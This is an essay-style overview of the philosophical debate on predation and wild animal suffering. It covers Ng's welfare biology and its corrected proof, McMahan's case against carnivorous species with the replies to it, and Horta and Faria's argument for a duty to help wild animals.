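# Predation, Wild Animal Suffering and the Duty to Intervene in Nature

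## What is the predation problem, and is there more suffering than enjoyment in the wild?

The predation problem is the question of whether concern for animals commits us to protecting prey from predators. Most people who think that animals matter object when a person hurts a gazelle for no good reason. A lion hurts the gazelle at least as badly. If pain is what makes the cruelty bad, must we also save the gazelle from the lion? Predation is part of the larger problem of wild animal suffering, which is the suffering of animals that live outside human care. Hunger, disease, weather and parasites also cause such suffering. Philosophers first raised predation to embarrass the defenders of animals. Some of those defenders now treat it as a serious practical question, partly because they believe that most wild animals live short and miserable lives.

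### The reductio and the replies to it

In 1892 the English writer Henry Salt argued that animals have rights. The Scottish philosopher David George Ritchie replied in 1895 that we would have to put blackbirds to death for eating worms and keep the cat in at night to protect the mice. Ritchie thought this ridiculous and concluded that animals have no rights. Environmental philosophers later revived the objection. Aaltola (2010) reports that J. Baird Callicott and Mark Sagoff held that if rabbits have rights, we must protect them against every violator, human or fox.

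The argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which rejects a claim by showing that it has an absurd consequence. Sözmen (2013) sets out an influential version based on suffering instead of rights. It starts from the assumption that we are obligated to alleviate avoidable animal suffering. Animals suffer when other animals prey on them, so we would be obligated to prevent predation. That is absurd, so we must reject the assumption.

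There are three ways to respond. The first is to agree with Ritchie that animals have no claims on us, though anyone who says this of a suffering gazelle has to explain why a suffering dog is different. The second is to accept that animals have claims on us but deny that these give us a duty to stop predators. The third is to accept the duty and deny that it is absurd.

Those who deny that the duty follows give different reasons. Peter Singer, the best-known utilitarian defender of animals, argued in 1973 that we should leave wildlife alone, at least for practical purposes. Judging by our record of trying to mould nature to our own aims, Singer was fairly sure that interference would increase total animal suffering. Lions play a part in the ecology of their habitat, and nobody could foresee the long-term effects of eliminating them. Tom Regan, the leading theorist of animal rights, argued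 on principle in 1983 that we do not owe sheep protection from wolves as a matter of justice, because a wolf is not a moral agent and so cannot violate a sheep's rights. The philosopher Dale Jamieson replied that if a boulder is about to crush a hiker, we ought to shout a warning, whether a murderer, a wolf or a landslide set it rolling. Regan granted that there might also be duties of beneficence, but still saw no duty to guard sheep.

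Ebert and Machan (2012) find this answer too easy. In *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals*, they argue that Regan's theory implies, in some cases, a duty *not* to help those in danger, which Regan would have rejected. One can repair the theory by allowing that beings without moral agency can violate rights, but then the fox does violate rights and we face Ritchie's question again.

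Sapontzis (1984), in *Predation*, attacked the argument at several points. He denied that preventing predation is absurd in any sense that would refute the premise. He argued that an ideal nobody can fully reach may still guide us toward what we can achieve, as other moral ideals do. He also denied that a duty to alleviate avoidable suffering by itself implies a duty to prevent predation.

Much of this dispute depends on the difference between a moral reason and a duty. A moral reason counts in favour of an act but may be outweighed, whereas a duty is what one is morally required to do once all the reasons are weighed. The gazelle's pain may give us a reason to stop the lion, while the lion's hunger, the effect on the herd and the other uses of our time give us reasons not to. Stopping the lion might also be permissible but not required. Ritchie's consequences look absurd only as duties,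 since hardly anyone finds it absurd that we have some reason to spare a gazelle. Sözmen takes a middle position, concluding that an obligation to intervene exists so far in particular cases but not globally.

The strength of our reason to intervene in nature depends on what wild animals' lives are like, and for a long time nobody tried to find out systematically.

### Welfare biology

In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) proposed a science of animal welfare. He complained that biologists study survival, fitness and numbers, and usually mean one of these even when they write "welfare". Ng defined welfare subjectively, as an individual's enjoyment minus its suffering over time. If we plot how good or bad an animal feels at each moment, with a horizontal line for feeling neutral, its welfare is the area above the line minus the area below it, which is the integral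 of the intensity of feeling over the period. This assumes that all feelings fit on a single scale, as Ng thought they do. A fine view and a cup of tea feel different, but he did not mind which he had if they matched in intensity, duration and side effects.

Welfare biology, as Ng defined it, examines organisms and their surroundings to find out how well or badly the organisms fare. Its three basic questions are which species are capable of welfare, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and how we can increase it. Ng told Carpendale (2013), in *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering*, that he modelled these on the three questions economics students learn (what to produce, how, and for whom).

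Ng used an evolutionary argument to address which species have welfare. Consciousness uses resources, so it must contribute to fitness. It can do so only by changing what an animal does, through rewards and punishments attached to the animal's choices. An animal whose every response is fixed in advance has no choices to influence, so Ng concluded that species without "plastic" (flexible) behaviour are not conscious. The converse, that all plastic species are conscious, needs a further assumption, which Ng considered reasonable but did not prove. Plasticity is also hard to identify. A goose that has begun to roll a stray egg back to the nest will finish the motion after an experimenter has taken the egg away, and some biologists infer that the goose is a mindless automaton. Ng objected that conscious beings also act automatically, recalling that as a learner driver he used to push in a choke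 that he had just seen was already in.

He insisted that welfare biology is a positive science, which describes what is the case rather than prescribing what ought to be done. Whether an animal has a toothache is a question of fact, even though the pain is subjective. Archaeologists and cosmologists also study things that are hard to measure. If we learn that doing X would raise the welfare of dogs, we still need a moral premise to conclude that we ought to do X, for instance that it is good to make some animals better off when no others become worse off. Even a complete welfare biology would supply only the facts to which such a premise applies, and by itself would give us neither a duty nor a reason to act.

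### The argument from numbers

Ng began the question of whether welfare in the wild is positive or negative by comparing how many offspring animals produce with how many survive to breed. If a population is roughly stable, each parent leaves about one offspring over its lifetime that survives to breed, and the rest die before they can. Brood size is therefore a rough guide to how many young die early for each one that survives. A starling lays 4 to 6 eggs in a clutch. According to the table Ng reproduced, a bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 at a time, an American lobster about 8,500, an eastern oyster half a million to a million, and a common scallop two million. Most of the young starve or are eaten. Ng found it difficult to imagine that such a life contains more enjoyment than suffering.

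Horta (2010), in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, developed the case using population biology. Ecologists use the term r-selection for the strategy of having very many offspring, most of which die young, and K-selection for having few and investing heavily in each. (The letters come from a standard equation of population growth, in which r is the rate of reproduction and K the number of animals the environment can support.) Horta acknowledges that many species mix the two, but invertebrates, which make up most of the animals on Earth, mostly follow r-selection, as do most fishes and amphibians. The typical wild animal is very small and will soon die, unlike the adult elephants and tigers we tend to picture.

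Two obvious objections are that many of these creatures may not be sentient, and that those that are may die too quickly to suffer much. Horta tried to answer both with the example of Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine. There were about 33,700 tons of them in 2007, which he converted into a million adults. At two million eggs per adult, two trillion eggs never become adults. He then assumed that only one egg in ten develops into a young fish, that each young fish has only a one in ten chance of being sentient, and that each sentient one suffers for just ten seconds. The expected total is still 200 billion seconds, or about 6,338 years, of suffering each time these cod reproduce.

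Horta later decided that these assumptions were too moderate and revised them in *Confutando la Visione Idilliaca della Natura* (Horta, 2020). Horta now counts only the 500,000 females as egg-layers, but assumes that half the eggs hatch, that the chance of sentience is 0.9, and that each death involves ten minutes of suffering. The total becomes roughly 8.55 million years of suffering, or 17.1 years among the young for every year that a mother lives. Horta infers that suffering overwhelmingly exceeds enjoyment.

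The example shows how large the quantities might be, but it is much weaker evidence about the balance. The revised total is 1,350 times the 2010 one, and the whole increase comes from guesses about hatching, sentience and duration. Spread over the million adults, the 2010 total comes to only about 2.3 days of suffering among the young per adult. If each adult cod enjoyed itself for a week of the year, at a similar intensity, enjoyment would outweigh that suffering. Horta notes that the revised conclusion would survive a seventeenfold cut in the chance that an egg yields a sentient animal, but it would not survive a return to his own earlier assumptions. Another difficulty is that the argument relies on the animals with enormous broods, which are invertebrates and lower vertebrates, and Ng considered it debatable whether these have plastic behaviour at all. His answer, in the interview with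 Carpendale, was that there are so many of them that even a 0.1 per cent probability of suffering matters enormously. That is a good argument for research, but it does not show whether suffering exceeds enjoyment, since the same discount applies to whatever enjoyment these animals have.

### The Buddhist Premise and the mistake in its proof

A count of deaths also leaves out how intensely animals feel pleasure and pain. The few survivors may enjoy life a great deal, while the many that die may feel rather little. Ng hoped to address this with a second argument, which treats pleasure and pain as incentives.

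Natural selection favours animals for which success (living to mate) feels better than failure, and the wider the gap between the two, the stronger the incentive. But producing feelings takes energy and tissue. Ng assumed that each further unit of feeling takes more resources than the last, which makes the amount of feeling a *concave* function of resources. He also assumed that suffering and enjoyment take about the same resources. Under these assumptions, a modest reward combined with a modest punishment creates the same incentive as a double reward but uses fewer resources, which explains why failure hurts instead of merely being less pleasant.

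Let E(C_E) be the enjoyment of one successful animal when the resources C_E go into producing it, let S(C_S) be the suffering of one that fails, and let there be n failures for every success. Selection then maximises E(C_E) + S(C_S), the gap in feeling, for a fixed total cost C_E + nC_S. One more unit of resources put into enjoyment widens the gap by E′(C_E), the slope of the enjoyment curve. The same unit put into suffering has to be shared among n failures, so it widens the gap by only S′(C_S)/n. At the optimum the two must be equal, which gives

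nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S).

Since n is greater than one, the suffering curve must be steeper at its point than the enjoyment curve is at its point. Because the curves flatten as they rise, this means that less goes into each failure than into each success. Where failure is common, each failure therefore hurts less relative to the joy of success, which Ng described as a "God-made" fairness between species. But based on a drawing of the curve with n = 2, he thought there would still be enough failures for total suffering, nS, to exceed total enjoyment, E. He called the claim that evolution produces more total suffering than total enjoyment the Buddhist Premise.

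It does not follow. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, retracted the proof, Ng himself being the second author. A simple family of curves shows the trouble. Let E = C_E^a and S = C_S^a, with a between 0 and 1, so that every curve in the family is concave as Ng required. Put these into the equation above and the resources stand in the ratio C_E/C_S = n^(1/(1−a)). Raising both sides to the power a gives

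E/S = n^(a/(1−a)).

Now take nine failures for each success.

| Exponent a | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of the nine failures | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3S | 9S | suffering |
| 1/2 | 9S | 9S | neither |
| 3/4 | 729S | 9S | enjoyment |

Ng's conclusion holds when a = 1/3 but fails by a wide margin when a = 3/4, even though the curve is still concave. More failures mean more sufferers, but they also mean that suffering brings less benefit for the resources it uses, so each sufferer suffers less. Ng's assumptions don't determine which effect is stronger.

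The corrected condition is that the *square* of the function is concave. Substituting n = S′/E′ from Ng's equation into the inequality nS > E gives SS′ > EE′, which means that the square of the suffering function is steeper at C_S than the square of the enjoyment function is at C_E. Because C_S is smaller than C_E, this holds whenever the squared curve flattens as it rises. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a curve may flatten in one stretch and steepen in another. For the power curves, the square is C^(2a), which is strictly concave when a is less than 1/2, as the table suggests.

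Groff and Ng found no evidence on whether the squared function is concave in real animals. There is some indirect support for the function itself being concave, since animals habituate to repeated stimuli and people get less out of each further gain, but the literature contains not even an intuition about the square. They also tried a logarithmic curve, by analogy with perception, where the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres is about as noticeable as that between lines of 100 and 110. The sign of net welfare was ambiguous again. When failures vastly outnumber successes, suffering predominates if the body's budget for feelings is large and enjoyment predominates if it is small, which hints, very tentatively, that animals with more intense experiences fare worse. They concluded that evolutionary theory alone should leave us agnostic. This was a considerable retreat for Ng, who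 had told Carpendale six years earlier that he put the probability of the Buddhist Premise above one half.

### Models and observation

Veit and Browning (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, point out that Ng's original paper contained no empirical data and did not seriously engage with the researchers who measure animal welfare. They share his definition of welfare as a balance of pleasure and pain, but object that philosophers and activists treated a speculative model as an established result, and that the uncorrected premise still appears in the literature. They see no need for a new discipline, because welfare scientists could extend the methods they already use on farms and in zoos to animals in the wild.

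The correction can also mislead. In February 2026, Lukas warned against overreacting to it in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. Lukas had met people who now reason that if an early death is nearly certain for an animal, evolution will have made it hurt less. That is plausible for an adult mayfly, which has a day or two to live, but not for a baby sea turtle. Most hatchlings die, but the survivors may need their limbs for another fifty to eighty years. Because selection works through those survivors, hatchlings already have the sense of pain they would need as adults, and they have it when birds attack them on the beach.

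Other kinds of suffering do not fit the model. Hunger has to keep hurting for as long as an animal needs food, however common it is, rather than teaching a lesson once. Arthritis in old age and pain from internal parasites may serve no function, and may persist because they do little to stop an animal from reproducing. An animal in permanent bliss, by contrast, would soon forget to eat. These points mostly count against the comforting reading of the correction, and some suggest that bad feelings are more common than good ones. But Lukas does not try to rebuild the Buddhist Premise on them, recommending instead that readers stay uncertain or form a view by studying the lives of particular animals. The post quotes Groff as agreeing that such arguments deserve relatively low weight. One commenter doubted that watching animals and judging how they feel is any more reliable, and that doubt is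 hard to dismiss until somebody has a tested way of measuring enjoyment in a wild fish.

### Which interventions depend on the balance

Much of the case for helping wild animals does not depend on whether there is more suffering than enjoyment in the wild. If a deer is starving in a hard winter, or has a disease that we can cure, its suffering gives us a reason to help whether or not deer in general enjoy their lives. Horta concedes this, although most of his paper tries to show that suffering prevails. The same is true of predation, since a gazelle's having had a good life so far is no reason to let a lion kill it. How strong such reasons are, and when they add up to a duty, are moral questions that we could not answer by adding up the pleasures and pains across nature.

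The balance of enjoyment and suffering matters when an intervention would prevent lives instead of improving them, but the relevant balance depends on which lives it would prevent. Lower birth rates, which Ng hoped science would one day make possible, would mostly prevent the lives of animals that die young. If those lives were bad, preventing them would increase welfare even if the total for the species were positive. The 2019 correction does not refute the claim that such lives are bad, since in the model every failure still involves some suffering. Eliminating a whole population or its habitat would prevent good lives as well as bad ones. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering could therefore support it on grounds of animal welfare only if the total were negative, and would have a reason to protect the habitat if the total were positive. Horta observes that not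 everyone counts this way. Negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering, and egalitarians, who give special weight to those who are worst off, may see reason to intervene even where happiness prevails.

The most drastic proposals therefore depend most on the premise with the least support. Groff and Ng suggest that, while the facts remain unknown, people concerned for wild animals should promote research and otherwise hold conventional views about conservation. Lukas adds that even someone convinced of the Buddhist Premise would have strong reasons not to campaign for destroying the rainforest, including that the destruction would be irreversible and its consequences unpredictable.

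## Would it be good to end predation? McMahan's argument and the replies

One can argue against predation without the Buddhist Premise. In *The Meat Eaters*, an essay for the *New York Times*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2010) argued from the badness of suffering alone that "we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species". Many of the newspaper's readers were indignant. Philosophers and scientists argued more calmly on an academic forum, beneath the National Humanities Center's version of the essay, also titled *The Meat Eaters*.

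### A reason to want predators gone

McMahan begins with the claim that suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it, whatever the cause. Torment is just as bad for a gazelle when a lion inflicts it as when a person does. Anyone able to prevent suffering has a moral reason to do so, though this reason is weaker than our reason not to cause suffering ourselves. McMahan therefore thinks our primary duty to animals is to stop tormenting and killing them for food and clothing. But because predators cause an enormous amount of suffering, he concludes that we also have a reason to want carnivorous species to disappear or become plant-eaters, provided that the change would not do more harm than it prevented.

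A commenter on the National Humanities Center forum argued that we can't reason from human cruelty to lions, because what is wrong with cruelty lies in the cruel person, and a lion is not a moral agent. Oscar Horta answered that a famine isn't wicked either, yet we have every reason to stop one. That seems right. As Jamieson's example of the hiker in the path of the boulder shows, we can have a reason to help even when there is no wrongdoer.

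McMahan wrote that it would be unwise to try to end predation on present knowledge, because the effects could be catastrophic, though many readers took his essay for a plan. He also did not claim that we have an obligation to intervene. Even if morality does not require us to prevent suffering in the wild, he wrote, we have a reason to prevent it, and we may act on that reason as long as we do not make things worse. He once went further on the forum, telling a commenter that if we can later limit animal suffering we "ought to do that as well". That sounds like a duty, but he gave no separate argument for it.

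On the same forum, the philosopher Paula Casal showed that a reason of this kind may carry little weight. Giving birth is painful for humans and other mammals, so by McMahan's reasoning we have a reason to want every species that bears live young to go extinct and be replaced by species that lay eggs. McMahan can accept this, since the pain of birth does count for something, but nobody would think that it settles whether there should be mammals. His conclusion about carnivores sounds so shocking largely because readers mistake one consideration for a final judgment.

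### How much does the suffering of prey matter?

It also matters how strong the reason to end predation is. In his 2015 book chapter *The Moral Problem of Predation*, McMahan considered only prey that can suffer and can have lives worth living. He believes that death also harms these animals, by depriving them of the good life they would have had, but he rests most of his case on their suffering. A kill can take 15 minutes or more. Some people speculate that a captured animal's brain releases natural painkillers, and soldiers have sometimes noticed a serious wound only after the fighting stopped. But people who survived a mauling have reported agony and terror. McMahan infers that some prey go numb and many do not.

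McMahan grants that pain often does more damage to a human life than to an animal's, because it can keep a person from doing something valuable or leave psychological harm that lasts for decades. The harder question is whether an animal's pain itself matters less because animals have a lower moral status. There is some reason to think it does. Most of us would save a human stranger with one day left to live rather than a stray dog with a month, even if the dog would lose more by dying. If moral status affects our reasons to save lives, it might also affect our reasons to relieve pain.

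McMahan responds by describing an orphaned baby with a genetic condition who will die within months and never have mental capacities beyond those of a newborn. The baby therefore lacks the capacities that are supposed to give persons their higher status, such as self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy. Yet it is hard to believe that its pain matters less than the same pain in an adult. If the baby's pain matters no less, then the pain of a dog with similar or greater capacities matters no less either. This is a good argument against anyone who bases moral status on mental capacities. Someone who bases it on membership of the human species can avoid the conclusion, but McMahan knows of no plausible explanation of why membership would give a being higher status. He concludes that we have a *strong* moral reason to prevent the suffering of wild animals when we can.

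McMahan still does not derive a duty for individuals. He thinks that problems such as poverty, war and predation are so vast that no individual has to make large sacrifices for any one of them. On his view, someone who works on predation goes beyond duty and so cannot be doing wrong, even if working on poverty would be better. That inference is doubtful. Nobody has to run into a burning building, but a man who goes in and could carry out two children as easily as one seems to do wrong if he leaves the second behind.

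### The Counterproductivity Objection

McMahan says there are two ways to end predation. We could sterilise predators, so that their species gradually died out without our killing any of them, or genetically alter them so that their descendants became herbivores. The genetic method was not technically possible when he wrote. Either large-scale intervention could backfire. Without predators, herbivores might multiply until they ran out of food, then die of hunger and disease, more slowly and in greater numbers than before. McMahan calls this the Counterproductivity Objection.

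Pat Duffy, a biologist, told the forum about a small-scale example of what can happen without predators. Moose colonised an island in Lake Superior before any wolves arrived, ate all the plants they could reach, and then starved in large numbers one winter. After wolves came, the numbers of both species stayed fairly stable.

McMahan accepts that the objection is strong against almost any attempt to reduce predation now, but he answers that there could be other ways to keep herbivore numbers down. In parts of the United States and Britain, people have driven out the animals that hunted deer and now shoot the deer instead, often leaving them wounded. McMahan thinks it would be better to limit births. Some American communities were already looking into sterilising deer without surgery in 2013, and he expects that scientists could develop a painless chemical for use in the wild that could be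 aimed at chosen animals.

He applies this to the same island. By 2013 its wolves were dying out from inbreeding, because the ice bridges that used to bring new wolves across the lake rarely formed. Three ecologists proposed bringing in wolves for the ecosystem's health, and did not mention what the moose would suffer. McMahan concedes that if the only alternative is a starving herd, the Counterproductivity Objection may favour bringing in wolves. But if people could control the herd's fertility instead, the wolves' only advantage would be that they might cost less, and he doubts that this could justify generations of avoidable suffering.

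Two of his critics on the forum thought evolution would defeat any such control. Suppose we engineered deer to have two fawns and then stop. A doe with a mutation that let her have more would leave more descendants, and her line would soon take over. Gerardo Camilo similarly argued that pure plant-eating may not be an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no alternative can displace once a whole population follows it. In a famine, the first herbivore to eat from a carcass survives and breeds, and its descendants can become hunters with no competition. McMahan replied that a strategy's stability depends on the environment. If we knew enough to remove predators without disaster, we could presumably also stop new ones from evolving.

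On this reply, people could still end predation without the starvation that the objection predicts, but they would have to supervise the breeding and diet of wild animals for ever. If they stopped, the starvation could follow. McMahan had asked what we should do if we could end predation "at little cost to ourselves", and permanent management of the world's ecosystems does not seem to meet that condition.

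### The Siberian tiger

The Siberian tiger provides a case in which nobody could appeal to ecological risk. McMahan (2010) raised it in *Predators*, his reply to critics, and developed it further in the 2015 chapter. Only a few hundred of these tigers remained, and their number had been low for so long that any disruption caused by their decline was already over. If the last of them disappeared, the ecosystem would presumably change very little. But it might also be fairly safe to bring back a large population to the region where tigers once flourished. On these assumptions, ecology gives us no strong reason to prefer either letting the tigers die out or restoring them.

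The choice then depends on values. Restoring the tigers would mean more terror and early death for the animals they eat, for as long as there are tigers. If we have a reason to prevent such suffering, it counts against restoring them. Someone who still wants them back must hold that the species is worth the suffering, either in itself or for its benefits to people, and cannot appeal to our ignorance of nature instead.

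The case is less clear than it looks, because the Counterproductivity Objection concerns both disruption and how herbivores fare once the ecosystem has settled. If hunger and cold kill the deer that tigers would have eaten, then more tigers would change how deer die without adding much to their suffering. McMahan says we have a reason not to restore the tigers if doing so would substantially increase suffering, but he does not show that it would.

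He also makes an exception if another predator would take the tigers' place, because their extinction would then be a loss with no gain. Wolves are the obvious candidate. In *Tigers and Wolves in the Russian Far East*, Miquelle, Stephens and colleagues (2005) considered the two species in terms of competitive exclusion, where one keeps the other out, and functional redundancy, where both play the same role in the ecosystem. If tigers do keep wolves out, losing tigers would lead to more wolves, and restoring tigers would partly replace killing by wolves with killing by tigers. The tiger case works as a test of our values, but whether it is good advice about real tigers depends on how wolves would respond.

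### What is a species worth?

Even if suffering would fall if tigers died out, the value of the species might justify keeping them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that people treat each existing species as sacred. They think it important that no species be lost, though hardly anyone thinks it important to create new ones. McMahan prefers to say that species may have impersonal value, meaning value that does not consist in being good for anyone.

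In 2010 McMahan tried to undermine the value of species by attacking the concept of a species. Biologists usually count animals as one species if they can interbreed, but this test fails for some chains of neighbouring populations, in which each group can breed with the next but the groups at the two ends cannot breed with each other. He also asked why the ability to have fertile offspring should give donkeys a special value that mules lack. The philosopher Alexandre Erler replied on an Oxford ethics blog, in *Should we rid the world of carnivores if we could?*, that this dismissed the value of species too quickly. Casal pointed out on the forum that islands and friendships are not worthless just because it can be hard to tell where one ends and another begins. McMahan conceded that a group of animals can have impersonal value even if the criteria that pick it out have no moral significance.

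McMahan's chapter relies instead on the claim that species are replaceable. If no new species could make up for the loss of an old one, every extinction since animals first appeared would have made the world worse. It would then have been better if the earliest species had all survived, even if most later ones, perhaps including ours, had never existed. This is hard to accept. If some primate could evolve only because some reptile had died out, the exchange looks like an improvement.

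That is a good objection to the view that nothing can make up for the extinction of a species, but not to every view that Dworkin's remarks might support. In McMahan's 2010 quotation, Dworkin said that people want existing species not to be extinguished "by us", two words that are missing from the quotation in the chapter. Someone can object to our *destroying* species without regretting the extinction of the trilobites. Casal added on the forum that many great paintings cover earlier ones, and that this gives us no reason to paint over the great ones. Something may be replaceable in principle even if nothing we could actually replace it with would be good enough.

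Even if the value of a species is irreplaceable, other values may outweigh it. McMahan imagines a rare and repellent carnivore with no ecological importance, which eats only the human inhabitants of a remote region. The inhabitants want to kill the last of these animals to protect themselves and their children, and nobody is offering to keep any in captivity. It is difficult to believe that the impersonal value of the species could be enough reason to stop them. If human suffering can outweigh that value, McMahan argues, the suffering of animals can too.

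The suffering that predators cause can outweigh the value of their species, but McMahan's example does not show that it does. He made his imaginary carnivore as worthless as possible and gave it human victims with a right to defend themselves, whereas tigers are magnificent and prey mostly on deer and boar. To conclude that tigers are not worth the suffering, we would need some idea of how much impersonal value they have, and McMahan himself says that it is hard to know even how to argue about that. His best point is that the killing would go on indefinitely, so the total suffering could be vast. This makes it plausible that suffering outweighs the value of some carnivorous species, but it does not establish his claim on the forum that reducing suffering "ought to trump" the preservation of species.

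We may not have to choose between reducing predation and preserving species. On Dworkin's view, having more members does not make a species more valuable. Victor Tadros, another philosopher on the forum, therefore suggested that we greatly reduce the number of predators without letting any species die out. McMahan agreed that this could achieve most of what he wanted, as long as enough animals remained to live decent lives together. He also conceded that it might be important to keep some Siberian tigers indefinitely, and that he should perhaps have written about reducing predation rather than ending it. But small populations of predators would be fragile, as the inbred wolves of Lake Superior show.

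### Playing God, and going against nature

McMahan expected the objection that ending predation would be playing God. He answered that there is no God whose role we could usurp, which is unlikely to persuade believers. His better answer, in the chapter, is that believers generally allow us to prevent people from inflicting unjustified suffering, by force if necessary, so it is unclear why preventing predators from coming into existence should be an offence. Erler also found the objection weak, because it would equally rule out contraception and vaccination. Stephen Webb, who supported McMahan on the forum, had argued from the Bible that we may work towards a less violent nature.

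The philosopher Ingmar Persson thought the phrase contained a sound warning against acting as though we were omnipotent and omniscient. He argued on the forum that if we exterminate carnivores now, we cannot use a gentler method that we discover later, and that this will always be true because our methods will keep improving. McMahan agreed that we should be cautious about irreversible steps, but pointed out that what counts as piecemeal change, which Persson favoured, depends on how much we know and can do. Persson's argument still counts against extinction in particular, because a species whose numbers we have only reduced can recover if we turn out to be wrong.

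The objection that ending predation would go against nature is weaker. McMahan replied that nature has no purposes and that a species isn't sacred just because it evolved. The ecologist Paul Falkowski had objected that McMahan's values "are not the values of nature", and Callicott had called it "biologically preposterous" to identify the happiest life with one free of pain. McMahan answered that biologists can tell us what an intervention would do, but that no biological theory implies that its results are good or bad. He is right, and the point applies to anyone who infers that there ought to be predators from their place in the food web.

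A more respectful version holds that wild animals can run their own lives. Regan wrote that they generally do not need our help in the struggle for survival and that we should let them be. McMahan replied that prey *species* survive without us, but individual prey often do not. In some species only about one in a hundred lives to adulthood. This refutes the idea that a gazelle caught by a lion is exercising its independence, but it is less clear that it answers the lion's claim to be left alone. McMahan imagines a chemical that would sterilize predators but also prolong their lives, so that extinction need not be bad for them. The extra years would be some compensation, though not for losing the chance to have young.

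### Ignorance, plants and the end of all animals

Many commenters told McMahan that he knew no ecology. This was mostly beside the point, because he had said that we know too little to act. The philosopher N. Ann Davis put the worry better on the forum, arguing that being able to imagine a world without predators, or wish for one, does not show that it is coherent, feasible or good overall. McMahan answered that he was only saying what we should do if the facts were different. That answer defends his conditional claim but leaves open whether its condition could ever hold.

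Others asked why a zebra may eat grass if a lion should not eat a zebra. McMahan replied on the forum that plants react to stimuli, but that no study shows they feel pain. Another commenter added that plants have no neurons. These replies are enough to answer the objection. If plants did turn out to suffer, we would have more suffering to worry about, but the zebra's suffering would be just as bad.

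Erler accepted much of the argument but would rather change carnivores than end them. Even if a vegetarian lion is a contradiction, he argued, we could make "vions" and "vigers", animals with the beauty of lions and tigers that do not hunt. Laboratory-grown meat might also let some carnivores keep eating meat. Responding to a similar suggestion on the forum, McMahan said that such a radical change might amount to creating a new species, and that we might then be able to design a herbivore more magnificent than a lion. This does not answer Erler, because the new animal, whatever we call it, would preserve more of what people value in lions than extinction would. Casal's praise of carnivores is a bigger problem for Erler, because she values the intelligence, planning and cooperation that hunting demands, and a vion might have little use for them. Laboratory meat also would not solve overpopulation,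 since someone would still have to keep the zebras that predators no longer ate from starving.

McMahan had most trouble with the charge that his argument proves too much. One scientist asked on the forum whether, if we want to end suffering, we shouldn't painlessly eliminate all animal life. In his direct reply, McMahan said only that extinction would be bad in some respects. The philosopher David Benatar then accepted the conclusion. Herbivores without predators would still suffer from injury, disease and old age, with no medicine to help them, so Benatar thought we have reason to desire the extinction of all conscious animals, though not to bring it about by killing.

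McMahan could reply that animals also enjoy their lives, so ending predation would give prey more of a good thing, while ending all life would take everything away. But this reply works only for animals whose lives are worth living. McMahan said on the forum that his view was closest to Horta's, that most wild animals' lives contain more bad than good, though he added that he lacked the expertise to hold it with confidence. If Horta is right, the reasoning that favours the extinction of tigers also favours the extinction of most of their prey. The 2015 chapter avoids this difficulty by considering only prey that can have lives worth living, which leaves open what we should want for the rest.

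## Do we have a duty to help wild animals? Horta, Faria and Nussbaum

McMahan argued only that we have a reason to prevent suffering in the wild. The philosophers Oscar Horta and Catia Faria argue that we have a duty to prevent it whenever we can do so without making things worse. Their argument also covers much more than predators.

### The argument from aid

In the introduction to *Animal Ethics in the Wild*, Faria (2023) starts from the assumptions that suffering is bad and that you ought to prevent something bad if you can do so without causing more harm elsewhere or giving up anything of similar importance. Peter Singer supported the second assumption with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom you could save by muddying your clothes and missing a class. His students always agree that they would have a duty to save her. Faria replaces the child with a chimpanzee. The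 rescuer gives up no more than before and the chimpanzee is in just as much trouble, so it is hard to see why the duty should disappear.

Something similar happened to the primatologist Jane Goodall. When polio paralysed some of the chimpanzees she was studying, she and her colleagues got the vaccine from Nairobi and fed it to the animals in bananas. Hardly anyone would say that they should have let the disease take its course. The argument behind this judgment runs as follows:

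1. We ought to help people whom natural causes are harming, when we can do so at an acceptable cost.
2. A difference of species does not justify treating similar interests differently.
3. So we ought to help wild animals whom natural causes are harming, when we can do so at an acceptable cost and can expect the animals affected to be better off overall.

The second premise rejects speciesism, which is giving an individual's interests less weight because of its species. Faria and Paez (2015), in *Animals in Need*, observe that we do not ignore people in similar need, and infer that ignoring animals is speciesist. Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, thinks the argument requires only that animals' interests have more than trivial importance, not that they count equally with ours. Someone who gives a chimpanzee's life a tenth of the weight of a child's should still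 ruin a pair of trousers to save the chimpanzee. Equality matters more to how much we ought to spend on helping animals.

The argument applies to harm from any cause, including hunger, disease and parasites as well as predators. These other harms are often easier to deal with, because curing a sick deer does not deprive a predator of food. Practical Ethics' *Should we intervene in nature to help animals?* (2014) points out that people have vaccinated wild animals against rabies and tuberculosis for decades. They did this mostly for human benefit, but it shows that such help is feasible. Feeding a starving population is riskier, since the survivors may breed and leave more animals to starve later, so Horta suggests supplying contraceptives along with the food.

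Faria concludes that we have a conditional duty to help. Where we cannot yet help, she thinks we ought to put ourselves in a position to do so, in practice through research. Horta agrees that learning how to intervene is now more useful than intervening on a massive scale, and that meanwhile we should vaccinate, feed and rescue animals where we can. The duty looks obvious in the pond case partly because no other animal goes hungry if the chimpanzee lives. Helping one animal in an ecosystem seldom leaves the others unaffected, so the argument is convincing for Goodall's bananas but much less so for rearranging a food web, where the duty depends on whether we can meet the condition about results.

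### The conflict with environmentalism

Environmentalists value species, ecosystems and landscapes, and many of them accept killing animals to restore a habitat. Faria and Paez value sentient individuals, because only they can suffer or enjoy anything. Both sides accept some interference in nature. In the blog post *Wild animals suffer too. Should we help them?* (2023), Faria notes that people intervene in nature continually, and proposes that they do so for the animals' welfare instead. Horta argues in *Population Dynamics Meets Animal Ethics* (2017) that anyone who rejects speciesism has strong reasons to help wild animals, even when this conflicts with environmentalist aims.

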